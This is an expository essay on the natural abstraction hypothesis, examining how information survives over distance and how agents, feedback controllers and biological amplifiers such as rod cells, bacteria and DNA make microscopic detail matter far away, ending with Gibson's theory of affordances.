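His solution is to count something as an agent only if it steers things many causal steps away. Its actions and observations are the contents of the summaries that pass between it and those things. These summaries leave out the collisions, except for what a few quantities such as temperature and pressure capture. The agent's exact boundary also matters less, because a summary that survives many steps is nearly the same wherever one measures it.

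By this definition, the locksmith's action is opening the door, and filing the key is not an action. That description is sensible for somebody across the street who wants to know what she is doing, but it doesn't reduce what she needs to know. If the agent's boundary moves outwards to include the key and the lock, the 12.9 bits become part of the agent's internal workings, but she still has to get them right. One reader raised a related worry that the definition seems to assume the agent already has the right concepts.

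Wentworth compares such an agent to a phased array, a field of small antennas whose waves add up to one strong beam. The array's effect at a distance depends heavily on close-range detail. If the waves from 100 identical antennas arrive in step, the signal has 10,000 times the power of one antenna's, compared with an average of only 100 times if their timing is random. Whoever controls the array must therefore know each antenna's position to within a fraction of a wavelength, although the distant receiver picks up a single signal.

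While defending the proposal, Wentworth considers a formula from dynamic programming, a method of planning backwards from a goal:

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here X is something far away, u(X) is how much the agent likes it, and u′(A) is the resulting value of a present action A. Any preference about distant things thus becomes a preference about what to do now. Wentworth worried that this might make distance irrelevant to the definition. He answered that the conversion works in only one direction, because many preferences about nearby things don't correspond to any distant goal.

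For an agent that has to act, the important part of the formula is the expectation, which depends on the agent's circumstances. In circumstances b, u′(A) is the expected value of u(X) given do(A) and b, which plays the same role as Q\*(b, A) on the ladder. The tenant's distant goal is always to sleep indoors, but the formula gives the highest value to a different key for each of the 7,776 codes, so she can't derive a preference between keys from her goal without knowing the code.

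### Agents with many goals

A single lock may seem an unfair test, since real agents have many goals over their lives. A result about such agents comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They consider agents that can carry out long sequences of subgoals nearly as reliably as the best possible agent. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine step by step or go and find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice reveals which plan is more likely to succeed. By posing many either-or goals of this kind, an observer can work out the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

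√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequences and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best agent. With n = 101, δ = 0 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.07. So the agent's behaviour must contain an accurate model of what each single action does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state.

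Only long plans require this accuracy. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can recover nothing useful about the probabilities from an agent that is competent only at producing immediate results. An agent that pursues distant goals may therefore need to know more about its next step than one that never looks ahead.

The theorem assumes a demanding set of goals that cover every state, near or far. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find these goals unnatural and ask what an agent with a single reward function must know. They consider a world with n states and m actions, and treat every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely beforehand. There are mⁿ policies, and by symmetry each is best in an equal share of the possible worlds. Learning which policy is best therefore gives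 exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the transition probabilities. The amount is the same for any reward that differs between at least two states, although different rewards give different information. With 100 states and four actions, it is 200 bits, whereas a full description of the world would take 39,600 real numbers. In more orderly worlds, such as the hallway, one rule covers many states, so the agent needs less information.

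An agent can therefore also ignore information that does travel. A person at the exit of the hallway can see which side the walker is on, but the walker doesn't need to keep track of it. Everyone in the street can see the colour of the tenant's front door, but the colour doesn't affect whether her key works. As an agent takes on more goals, it will need more of the information that travels, so this half of the gap narrows. If the tenant decides to repaint the door, she will need to know its colour. But she will also need to know how thick the paint is and whether the old coat is flaking, so new goals can widen the other half, which is information that the agent needs but that doesn't travel.

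## Predicting from afar and steering from nearby

Most people want a gas to push a piston or warm a room, and they can predict whether it will from its pressure and temperature. Somebody might instead want to know where one particular molecule is, which seems to require information that isn't available at a distance. Martín Soto put this case to Wentworth in a conversation he published in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024). Wentworth answered that even this person has nothing better to track than pressure, volume and temperature.

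### One molecule in a gas

Soto began by suggesting that natural abstractions depend on goals. People find the concept of pressure useful because they care about large-scale patterns, but someone who cared only about one molecule would not find it useful.

Wentworth disagreed. Suppose an observer measures the gas now and wants to predict its later state. Pressure, volume and temperature hold nearly all the information that the earlier state contains about the later one. The molecule's position is part of the later state, so the same three numbers also hold nearly everything she can learn about that position. He allowed one exception, which is that if she wanted only the tenth digit of the position, no measurement would help and she would have no use for any summary.

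Soto replied that pressure carries no information about where the molecule is. One can sort the possible states of the gas by pressure or by the molecule's position, and knowing a state's place in one sorting gives no information about its place in the other.

These two claims are compatible. A statistic that is sufficient for the whole later state is also sufficient for each part of it, but it may contain more than that part requires. The observer can infer from the three numbers only that the molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, and she could infer that from the box alone. Soto is right that pressure is no use to her. Wentworth has to argue that nothing else would be any use either, and he went on to do so. Observers' instruments fix what they can distinguish, so their only choice is how much more information to discard. Chaos then makes the molecule's position at a "significantly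 later time" depend on digits that no realistic instrument could have read at the start.

Soto concluded that if instruments determine what there is to summarise, observers with different senses may have different natural abstractions, and Wentworth agreed.

### One measurement and a long wait

The argument from chaos assumes that the observer measures the gas once, waits, and leaves it alone in the meantime. Wentworth's claim in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* that a superintelligence could do no better is also about how precisely it measures the initial conditions. A commenter on *A primer on chaos* made the assumption of a single measurement explicit. He argued that no algorithm, however intelligent, can predict a pool game more precisely than its camera measures the balls, but noted that this assumes a single frame, since repeated observations would help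 a little.

The wait may also have to be longer than "chaos" suggests. The online thread *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds* is about a mole of argon in a box one metre across, and whether somebody who knew every atom's position and velocity, except for an error of one angstrom (about the width of an atom) in a single position, could predict which half of the box would hold more atoms after 20 seconds. One participant estimated that the error would reach its maximum within about a tenth of a second. Another pointed out that collisions keep a single atom from getting far. In 20 seconds it typically moves about 3 centimetres at the density of ordinary air, or 20 centimetres in this thinner gas.

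That distance grows with the square root of time, so the atom needs about eight minutes to wander a metre in the thin gas and nearly six hours at ordinary density. Until then, someone who noted its starting position can estimate where it is better than she could from pressure, volume and temperature. Chaos makes the atom's exact position unpredictable almost at once, but its rough position stays predictable for much longer, and Wentworth's claim is true of the atom only after that longer time.

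### Seven collisions on a billiard table

A billiard player can look again and touch the balls as well as wait. In a discussion under one of Wentworth's essays, a reader said that a player walking round the table changes the gravitational pull on a ball enough to make its path unpredictable after about seven collisions. Wentworth doubted this. He put the force at around 10⁻⁹ newtons and assumed that an error roughly doubles at each collision, so it would grow only 128-fold in seven. The reader answered that each collision multiplies the error by the distance to the next collision divided by the radius of a ball. This ratio could be 30, and 30⁷ is about 22 billion. Wentworth accepted the correction. A force of 10⁻⁹ newtons shifts a one-kilogram ball by a nanometre or so in a second. That shift would still be too small to see after growing 128-fold, but growth of 22 billion times would make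 it more than twenty metres, far longer than the table.

The growth comes from the curve of the ball. In AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger works out a similar case, in which a pinball bounces off a fixed round disk. He compares two paths that start a tiny distance apart. They meet the disk where its surface faces in slightly different directions, so the ball leaves at different angles. For a nearly head-on hit on a disk of radius R, a gap of db between the paths becomes a difference in direction of about 2db/R. After the ball has travelled a further distance L, the gap is roughly 2L/R times as wide as before, and it is wider still if the hit was glancing.

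Suppose a forecaster and a player can both measure a ball's position to within a thirtieth of a millimetre, about half the width of a hair. The forecaster measures once, before the first collision, while the player measures after every collision and nudges the ball back onto its planned path.

| Collisions | Forecaster's error | Player's error just before she corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm |
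| 2 | 3 cm | 1 mm |
| 3 | 90 cm | 1 mm |
| 4 | the whole table | 1 mm |
| 7 | the whole table | 1 mm |

To be accurate to within a millimetre after seven collisions, the forecaster would have to know the starting position to within 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, about one two-thousandth of the width of an atom. The player never has to deal with more than one thirtyfold increase in error at a time.

Predicting from afar and steering from nearby require the same amount of information. Seven collisions, each magnifying small differences thirtyfold, need 34 bits, whether someone gathers them all at the start or 4.9 at a time. The forecaster needs them all at the start, while they are still in digits far too small to read. Each collision makes old measurements worthless, but it also magnifies the next few digits until an ordinary camera can pick them up, so someone who keeps watching can read them then.

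This changes how we should view Wentworth's loophole. On a table 2.5 metres long, the tenth binary digit of a ball's position corresponds to about 2.4 millimetres. Nobody can forecast that digit seven collisions ahead, so a summary for forecasters rightly leaves it out. But the player can see it, and it may determine whether the next shot goes in.

This is consistent with the telephone theorem. If we count the player as part of each layer, the successive states of table and player can still form a Markov chain, and information about the starting position still can't increase. But which information survives along the chain now depends partly on her. She can preserve the ball's position by repeatedly returning it to one spot, and such corrections can have lasting large-scale effects.

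### How many bits it takes to hold something steady

Engineers call the player's method feedback control: she measures a system again and again and corrects the error each time. The *data-rate theorem* gives the least information this requires. Suppose that small errors in a system grow or shrink by fixed factors a₁, a₂, … at each step, one for each independent direction in which the system can drift. To keep the errors bounded in the presence of noise, the controller must receive information at a rate of

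R > Σ log₂ |aᵢ| bits per step

where the sum includes only the factors larger than 1, since errors in the other directions don't grow. According to the short history in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), Tatikonda and Mitter were among those who proved general versions for systems without noise, and Nair and Evans among those who extended the result to noisy ones. For a single factor of thirty, the threshold is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits.

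A counting argument shows where this number comes from. Suppose the player knows only that the ball is within a distance C of its planned path. She takes a reading that can have M different values, so it can tell her which of M equal slices the ball is in, and she corrects for the middle of that slice. The remaining error is at most C/M. The next collision multiplies it by thirty and adds a fresh disturbance of at most B:

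C′ = (30/M)C + B

If M is 30 or less, the bound C keeps growing. If M is larger, it settles at B/(1 − 30/M).

| Values the reading can take | Bits per collision | Bound on the error if B = 0.1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.9 | roughly doubles each time |
| 30 | 4.9 | grows by 0.1 mm each time |
| 31 | 4.95 | settles at 3.1 mm |
| 60 | 5.9 | settles at 0.2 mm |
| 300 | 8.2 | settles at 0.11 mm |

Real disturbances may have no upper limit, and a single large one could throw the ball outside the range that the readings cover. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that 31 values are still enough for a growth factor of thirty if very large disturbances are rare, and that 30 are too few. Their controller occasionally uses a reading to check whether the system is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller searches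 wider and wider ranges until it finds the system, then narrows the range again. The researchers add that many realistic systems have growth factors between 1 and 2, for which one bit per step is enough.

A broom balanced upright on a palm is such a system. If the broom is a metre long, a slight lean grows about 2.7-fold every quarter of a second, so balancing it requires about 5.5 bits per second for each of the two directions in which it can fall. Someone who checked ten times a second could in principle balance it by noting only whether it leaned left or right, and forward or back.

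So the amount of information can be very small, but it has to be fresh. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter showed that the standard measure of a link's capacity isn't strict enough when the link from sensor to controller is noisy. That measure is the highest rate at which the link can carry bits with as few errors as one likes, and it allows the sender to spread a message over a long code. A controller can't wait for the end of a long code while the broom falls. The link needs enough of what Sahai and Mitter call *anytime capacity*, which also accounts for how soon the bits become reliable.

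The figure of 4.9 bits needs care when applied to billiards, because the growth factor changes from shot to shot. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* notes that the formula carries over to nonlinear systems held near an equilibrium point. Keeping such a system within a region is a different problem, as is recovering it from any starting state. The formula is a fair guide while the player's errors are small, but not once the ball has missed its target entirely.

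### What a measurement is worth

A more general limit applies to chaotic and nonlinear systems as well. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how far a controller can reduce the entropy of a system for an outside observer. They compared feedback with *open-loop* control, in which the controller acts in the same way whatever state the system is in, as a handbrake does. For a single action, they proved that

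ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy with feedback, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without measuring the state, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller C has gathered about the state X. Each bit of information gathered lets the controller reduce entropy by at most one bit beyond ΔH_open.

A fair coin lies in a closed box with a lever that turns it over. Pulling the lever without looking can't make the coin more predictable. Someone who looks first can make sure that it shows heads, which removes one bit of uncertainty. If she misreads the coin 10 per cent of the time, as the copyists did with B, she gets only 0.53 bits of information from looking. The coin then ends up heads nine times in ten, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

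The proof in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a controller with a reading as a blind controller that faces fewer possible states. The reading lowers the uncertainty about the state by I(X; C) on average, and the action then lowers it by at most ΔH_open.

Chaos makes the blind term negative. Touchette and Lloyd consider a simple chaotic equation with one adjustable setting, and suppose that every permitted setting stretches small errors. The best a blind controller can do is choose the setting that stretches them least. If that setting multiplies errors by thirty, uncertainty rises by 4.9 bits per step, and the controller must gather at least 4.9 bits per step to stop the rise, which is the same minimum that the data-rate theorem gives.

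The bound is only an upper limit, since a player could gather many bits about the scratches on a ball without improving her shot. The blind term is also a reason to doubt that controllers always need detail. A funnel brings a marble to the same hole wherever it lands, and pushing a piston halfway into a box of gas removes one bit of uncertainty about a molecule's position without anyone measuring it. A skilled agent can often arrange things so that it doesn't need the detail. According to AI Impacts, professional pinball players mostly catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the disks where its path is chaotic.

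### Fine enough and fast enough

Touchette and Lloyd compare a feedback controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses the positions and velocities of individual molecules to make a gas more orderly. Nobody can do this for a whole box of gas by correcting each molecule in turn, as a rough calculation shows. At ordinary density, a molecule collides about 10¹⁰ times a second and travels about 70 nanometres between collisions. Its radius is about 0.2 nanometres, so the rule for billiard balls gives a growth factor of 350 per collision, or about 8 bits. For the 10²³ molecules in a four-litre box, the controller would need around 10³⁴ bits per second.

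It would also need to be within 1.5 centimetres of a molecule to see it and send back a correction before its next collision, because light travels only 3 centimetres in the time between two collisions. If the four-litre box is a cube, it is 16 centimetres across, so no device on the walls could correct a molecule in the middle in time. Wentworth's conclusion therefore holds for the gas as a whole, even for an agent that may measure and act as often as it can.

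Turbulent air or water is an intermediate case between the gas and the billiard table. Its eddies are chaotic, so a forecast from one measurement soon fails, but they are far larger and slower than the motions of molecules. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies the same kind of analysis to reducing drag in a turbulent flow along a wall. The method, called opposition control, acts at the wall to counter the motion of the nearby fluid. The controller needs current information about that fluid, which a single earlier measurement can no longer provide, but it doesn't need information about individual molecules. Living cells control some things at a finer scale. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes work showing that the number of signalling events limits how well a cell can control fluctuations in the numbers of its own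 molecules.

A detail that chaos makes useless to a forecaster can therefore be essential to a controller, but only if the controller can sense it and act before its effects grow too large to control. Soto's conclusion should be broadened to say that the useful summary depends on what an agent can do and how quickly, as well as on what it can sense.

Soto and Wentworth both expected such differences to shrink as agents become more capable. People can't see infrared light, but they have built thermal cameras. Soto suggested that an agent would begin to care about controlling the position of a single electron if somebody's survival depended on it. Capable agents might well end up with similar concepts this way. But the concepts that new instruments add would often describe close-range detail. Agents would agree on those concepts because they had similar tools and uses for them, not because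 of what the world preserves at a distance.

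## How agents make microscopic detail matter far away

Someone with a thermal camera can photograph a faintly warm patch on a wall and send the picture abroad. Without the camera, the warmth would spread into the room and soon have no detectable effect, even in the next street. The camera is an amplifier, a system that makes a microscopic difference produce a large or distant one. Many instruments are amplifiers, and so are living things.

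### Large effects and many bits

Let X be a microscopic variable, such as whether one particular molecule has changed shape, and let Y be something far away. A system amplifies X at Y if it meets two conditions:

1. Changing X makes a much larger change in Y. The ratio of the two changes is the system's *gain*.
2. Y carries information about X even for someone who knows none of the other microscopic details. That is, I(X; Y) is well above zero, and would be close to zero without the system.

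Chaos meets only the first condition. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth imagines a chaotic system in which one binary digit of the later state is 1 if an odd number of the first hundred binary digits of the initial state are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any one of the hundred flips the result, but someone who sees the result learns nothing about any single digit unless she knows the other 99. Much like this system, a billiard table enlarges every small difference at once, whereas an amplifier enlarges one and keeps the others out.

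No amplifier can add information about X. If the signal passes through a device D on its way to Y, then X → D → Y is a Markov chain, and the data processing inequality gives

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; D)

An amplifier can prevent further losses, usually by making copies. In the line of copyists, each person had a 10 per cent chance of getting B wrong, and only 0.008 bits about it were left after ten steps. If everyone, starting at the source, writes B fifteen times and each reader goes by the majority, the majority is wrong only about once in 30,000 steps, and 0.996 bits survive to the tenth person. But if the tenth person is the first to use this method, she preserves only the 0.008 bits that reached her. An amplifier therefore has to be near the detail, where the information still exists. It also needs a supply of energy, because a microscopic event rarely has enough of its own to move anything large.

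Wentworth proved a matching result about control. He measures how strongly an agent steers something by comparing the probabilities of the outcomes when the agent is at work, P_opt, with some reference probabilities, P_ref:

D(M) = Σ P_opt(m) log₂ [P_opt(m) / P_ref(m)]

If a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots, and somebody tips the box so that it lands in one of the 4 on the lower side, she has applied two bits of optimization. Now let M₀ be the agent's actions and M₁, M₂, … successive layers of the world around it, each of which responds to the one before in the same way whether or not the agent is at work. Expanding the divergence for two neighbouring layers in both orders gives

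D(Mᵢ) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁)

The last term can't be negative, so the number of bits can't increase with distance. A comment on the proof gives the example of a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second. A player can supply 36 million bits in an hour, so any outcome she can bring about in that time must have a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000 under random inputs.

The theorem does not limit the size of the effect. A reader imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then reshapes the world. Wentworth agreed that this would be a small amount of optimization, since somebody typing at random has some chance of producing those lines. But he pointed out that the sender could not also choose the superintelligence's goal without supplying more bits. Likewise, the tenant can open a door of any weight with 12.9 bits. The number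 of bits also depends on the reference. Another reader noted that it has no upper limit if the reference is a player who never touches the keyboard.

### One photon in a rod cell

Rods are the cells in the eye that provide vision in dim light. Rieke and Baylor (1998), in *Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina*, call them nearly perfect photon counters. They say a rod needs enough gain to make the effect of the photons measurable, but it must also catch photons efficiently, produce little noise in the dark, and respond in much the same way each time.

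A photon changes the shape of one molecule of rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein in rod cells. While active, that molecule switches on many molecules of transducin, a messenger protein. Pairs of these activate an enzyme that breaks down the substance holding open channels in the cell's outer membrane. Some channels close, so less current flows into the cell.

| Stage | Effect of one photon |
|---|---|
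| Rhodopsin | 1 molecule changes shape |
| Transducin | about 84 molecules switch on |
| Enzyme | about 18 molecules are active at the peak |
| Current into the cell | falls by 4 to 5 per cent |

The figure for transducin comes from simulations in *A quantitative account of mammalian rod phototransduction with PDE6 dimeric activation*, and the figures for the enzyme and the current from *Implications of dimeric activation of PDE6 for rod phototransduction*. Altogether, around a million fewer ions enter the cell. The energy for this comes from the cell, not the photon. The cell constantly uses energy to pump ions out, and the photon closes some of the channels through which they flow back.

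Heat can also change the shape of a rhodopsin molecule, which then sets off the same cascade. According to *Origin of the low thermal isomerization rate of rhodopsin chromophore*, a rod contains tens of millions of these molecules, yet false signals come a few minutes apart. If there are 50 million molecules and one false signal every three minutes, each molecule goes nearly 300 years on average without causing one. *Origin of Discrete and Continuous Dark Noise in Rod Photoreceptors* traced the false signals to rhodopsin by showing that mouse rods with half the usual amount produced half as many false signals.

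Suppose a rod is equally likely to absorb one photon or none in a given third of a second, and always responds when it absorbs one. If it also gives one false signal every three minutes, its response carries 0.99 bits about whether it absorbed a photon. The response involves holding back a million ions, but it carries slightly less information than the 1 bit in the absorption that caused it.

The signal from a single photon may reach perception. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, sent single photons into volunteers' eyes and found that the volunteers detected them more often than chance would predict. Most such signals probably never get that far. In the dimmest light, fewer than one rod in a thousand is responding to a photon at any moment, while all of them produce noise. If the retina added up their outputs, the noise would drown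 out the signal, so it discards small responses. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* describes one pathway that eliminates almost all single-photon responses, and leaves open whether another carries them to perception. The photons in Tinsley's experiment affected a published paper partly because the researchers had asked the volunteers to watch for them.

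### A bacterium following a scent

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a nearly straight run for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, the bacterium tends to run for longer, so it gradually drifts towards the source.

In 1977 Berg and Purcell, in *Physics of Chemoreception*, worked out how precisely a cell could measure a concentration. Molecules reach it at random, so any count of them is uncertain. For a cell of radius a that measures for a time T, where the chemical has concentration c and diffusion constant D, the smallest possible fractional error is roughly

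Δc/c ≈ 1/√(TDac)

An ideal counter the size of a bacterium could measure a concentration of one micromole per litre to within 1 per cent in about a hundredth of a second, while a single receptor would need 17 seconds. *E. coli* seemed to compare concentrations over about one second. Berg and Purcell concluded that its design was "nearly optimum" and that essentially every molecule it captured helped it steer.

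Later measurements don't support that conclusion. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, combined recordings of swimming cells with measurements of the first enzyme in their signalling pathway. In a gradient about a centimetre long, a typical cell picks up around 0.01 bits per second, or one bit every 100 seconds, although it has to decide about once a second whether to tumble. It still climbs the gradient at about two thirds of the maximum speed possible with that little information.

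Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, then calculated that in shallow gradients the arriving molecules carry about a hundred times as much information as the cell encodes. At one micromole per litre, about 120,000 molecules reach the sensor each second. If the concentration rises by 10 per cent per millimetre, a typical run up the gradient raises that number by about 170, while chance alone makes it vary by about 350. Even an ideal counter would often be wrong. The cell's internal noise is much greater than the noise in the arrivals, and later steps in the pathway can't recover information lost at the first enzyme.

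So the bacterium amplifies a trend in concentration, which is already a summary of many molecules, and individual molecules hardly matter. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis fairly well. At the drift speeds that Mattingly and colleagues measured, a cell in such a gradient moves about 1.5 millimetres an hour, or several hundred times its own length. But a cell responds only to chemicals for which it has receptors. A harmless chemical that it can't detect may have an equally clear trend in the same drop of water, but that trend won't affect where the bacteria are an hour later.

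### One changed letter of DNA

Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one building block of a protein. The 23rd triplet in the human gene for rhodopsin is normally CCC, which specifies proline. If the middle C changes to A, the triplet becomes CAC and specifies histidine. People who inherit this change develop retinitis pigmentosa, in which the rods gradually die. If the last C changes to A instead, the triplet becomes CCA, which still specifies proline, so the protein is unchanged. *Monogenic Retinal Diseases Associated With Genes Encoding Phototransduction Proteins* reviews disorders caused by faults in single genes of the rod's cascade and its counterpart in colour vision.

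A pair of DNA letters weighs about 10⁻²¹ grams. Specifying which of the three billion letters in the human genome changed, and which of three other letters replaced it, takes about 33 bits. The growing body copies that letter into trillions of cells, and around a hundred million rods in each eye use it to make rhodopsin. Copying from parent to child gets about one letter in a hundred million wrong, compared with one in ten for the copyists.

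Each child of a carrier has an even chance of inheriting the letter. If every carrier has three children, the expected number of carriers grows by half in each generation, so one carrier would have, on average, about 58 descendants carrying the letter in the tenth generation. Many lines of descent lose the letter, but the others preserve it almost perfectly.

The two mutations are the same chemical substitution, one letter apart, and a cell copies both equally well. Only one affects sight, because of how cells translate triplets into proteins. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, gives a similar example from RNA, a close relative of DNA. Many different RNA sequences fold into the same structure, so over evolutionary time the structure changes more slowly than the sequence.

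### The last tree on Earth

Wentworth has used DNA to explain how a feature hidden inside things can still be information at a distance. Nobody can see a tree's genetic sequence from across a field, but other trees of the species, miles away, have nearly the same sequence because they all inherited it over generations from common ancestors.

Wentworth then imagines that the Earth has been destroyed and a single tree remains. Much of its DNA sequence would predict nothing far away, so it would no longer be a natural abstraction, even though the molecules in the tree could be the same in both cases. He also points out that one tree contains many copies of its DNA in different cells, and that a single strand lasts a long time, so the sequence would still be a natural abstraction at short enough distances. If the tree dropped a seed into good soil, a change to one letter might affect a whole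 forest a thousand years later.

A reader had suggested that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict things far away. Wentworth agreed, and replied with the example of the tree to show that this can also happen without agents.

The kilogram is an example of agents making microscopic detail matter far away. Until 2019, it was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. A fingerprint on that cylinder, unlike one on an ordinary piece of metal that size, could have shifted the results of precise weighings around the world once laboratories had compared their own standards with it.

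New instruments can have a similar effect on categories. In the AXRP interview, Filan asks about whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth answers that whales share features with both fish and mammals, and that their body shape is still easier to understand by comparing them with fish. But once sequencing machines could turn DNA into text, the information that had always been in whales' genomes became easy to use, and evolutionary descent became the more useful way to classify animals for most purposes.

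### Agents that help to create what they observe

The equation for the far summary uses P(far variables | X), which depends on everything between X and the far variables, including any agents. The same object can therefore have different far summaries in two worlds with the same laws of physics, because different agents surround it. For example, nobody could tell from the metal alone that the mass of the Paris cylinder would matter in Tokyo.

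This complicates the argument for convergence. In Wentworth's account, the world determines which information travels, and minds then learn it. If minds also help determine which information travels, they may agree partly because of their own actions.

Flack studied a case of this kind in a group of macaques. After losing enough fights to another animal, a macaque begins to signal submission to it, even when the two are at peace. A macaque has power to the extent that the group agrees it can win fights. Individuals seem to estimate their own power from how many of these signals they receive and from whom, and they adjust their behaviour accordingly. The most powerful can break up other animals' fights, because nobody challenges them.

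Power is a good summary because its distribution changes slowly, even though macaques may fight many times an hour. It therefore predicts the consequences of an encounter better than the latest fight does, and a macaque that tracks it can forget the details of old fights. But power is only loosely related to fighting ability, and depends partly on how the animals form and combine their opinions. Flack compares it to a share price, which is loosely related to the value of the firm. When the underlying facts contribute little to such a variable, she describes the individuals as "constructing their macroscopic worlds". She proposes measuring the facts' contribution with conditional mutual information.

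Two groups of macaques with the same fighting abilities could therefore settle on different distributions of power. Each would be a real regularity that helped the animals in its own group, and a newcomer would benefit from learning it. But an observer who knew only the animals' strength and skill could not predict which distribution would emerge.

### Counting the amplifiers as part of the world

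A defender of the hypothesis can answer that rods, bacteria and biologists are physical systems too. The definition of a far summary already covers whatever lies between X and the far variables, so it includes them. Each one passes on very little information, such as 0.99 bits from a rod or 0.01 bits per second in a bacterium, so the far summary is still small when they count as part of the world.

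The first part of this answer is right. The laws of physics don't determine whether people in a country drive on the left or the right, but any newcomer, whether a person or a machine, can find out in minutes. A summary that depends on agents can be just as objective as one that doesn't, and minds that live among the same agents can learn the same summaries. This supports a narrower convergence than the one originally claimed. Two minds in similar physical surroundings but among different agents might agree about pressure and disagree about which pieces of metal matter.

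The claim about size is weaker, because small contributions can add up. The human genome holds up to six billion bits, at two bits per letter, and people pass nearly all of it on. Wentworth accepts that a species' DNA sequence is a summary too large for a human brain, but replies that people can recognise that it exists, refer to it and reason about it without knowing the letters. That is true, but then the concept in their heads only points to the summary and contains very little of it.

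Recording devices increase the total further. Somebody who films a speck of dust through a microscope and posts the video online sends megabytes of close-range detail around the world. The video contains only a tiny fraction of the information needed to describe every atom in the speck, so most of the detail still stays local. But the size and content of the summary now depend on which speck she chose, how closely she filmed it and whether anyone cared to watch, rather than on noise.

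The person holding the camera can't use a summary of what matters far away to decide what deserves her attention, because that summary depends on her decision. The speck's shape becomes information at a distance if she films it, but affects nothing beyond the table if she leaves it alone. She has to start from what she wants and what she could do with the things in front of her.

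## Affordances: perceiving what can be done

The American psychologist James Gibson built a theory of perception around what an animal can do with the things in front of it. He invented the noun *affordance* for whatever an object or place offers a particular animal, whether good or bad. A floor affords standing on, a cliff edge affords falling off, and a stone of the right size affords throwing. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book, Gibson argued that affordances are what people normally notice when they look at things. They can pick out colours, shapes and sizes if a psychologist asks them to, but seldom need to.

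### Surfaces measured against a body

A surface can support an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but how large or rigid is enough depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. A person can sit on a supporting surface if it is also about knee-high, so a good height for a child is too low for an adult.

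An affordance doesn't depend on what the animal wants at the moment. Kurt Koffka, a colleague of Gibson's, thought that a postbox attracts only someone with a letter to post, and that the attraction is therefore part of that person's experience of the box. Gibson answered that the box always affords posting letters to anyone who writes them and lives in a community with a postal service. The person's needs affect only whether they notice the affordance. In a Markov decision process, affordances concern which actions are available and what they would do, while the reward determines which action is best.

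Affordances also differ from categories of object. The same stone can be used as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and Gibson thought that people can see these uses without first classifying the stone. So two agents could agree on which things are stones but see quite different uses for them.

Gibson's explanation of how observers see what things can be used for begins with light. Light bounces between surfaces until it reaches every open point from many directions, and the pattern at each point depends on the layout of the surrounding surfaces. As an observer moves, the pattern changes, but some relations within it stay the same. Gibson called these invariants. On flat ground, for example, the horizon crosses objects at the observer's eye height. If the top of a wall lines up with the horizon, the wall is as high as the observer's eyes, however far away it is.

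Most theories of vision start from the opposite assumption. Richard Gregory, whom *Optic Flow* quotes, began a 1966 book with the tiny, distorted, upside-down images the eyes receive. Many different scenes could produce the same image, so on this view the brain must use what it already knows to infer the most likely scene, and then work out what the objects in it are good for. Gibson objected that this explains knowledge of the world by assuming the perceiver already has some. He added that if several features always occur together, an animal can respond to their combination as a single pattern, without registering each feature separately.

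*Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) defines Gibson's kind of information more strictly. A pattern of light *specifies* a property if, in the animal's habitat, the laws of nature produce that pattern only when the property is present. P(property | pattern) is therefore close to 1, whereas even a weak correlation gives some mutual information. One of Warren's students trained a small neural network to catch a ball and varied the correlation between its visual input and where the ball would arrive. Training became shorter once the correlation passed 0.90, and much shorter above 0.95.

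### Where an affordance belongs

Psychologists still disagree about what affordances are, and Gibson offered examples instead of a single definition, according to *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), an online commentary. Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, describe the two main positions. One is Michael Turvey's, which treats affordances as dispositions of the environment. Sugar is soluble even in a dry jar, and it dissolves when it meets water. Similarly, a step is climbable even when no animal is there, and this disposition is realized when an animal with the right abilities meets the step.

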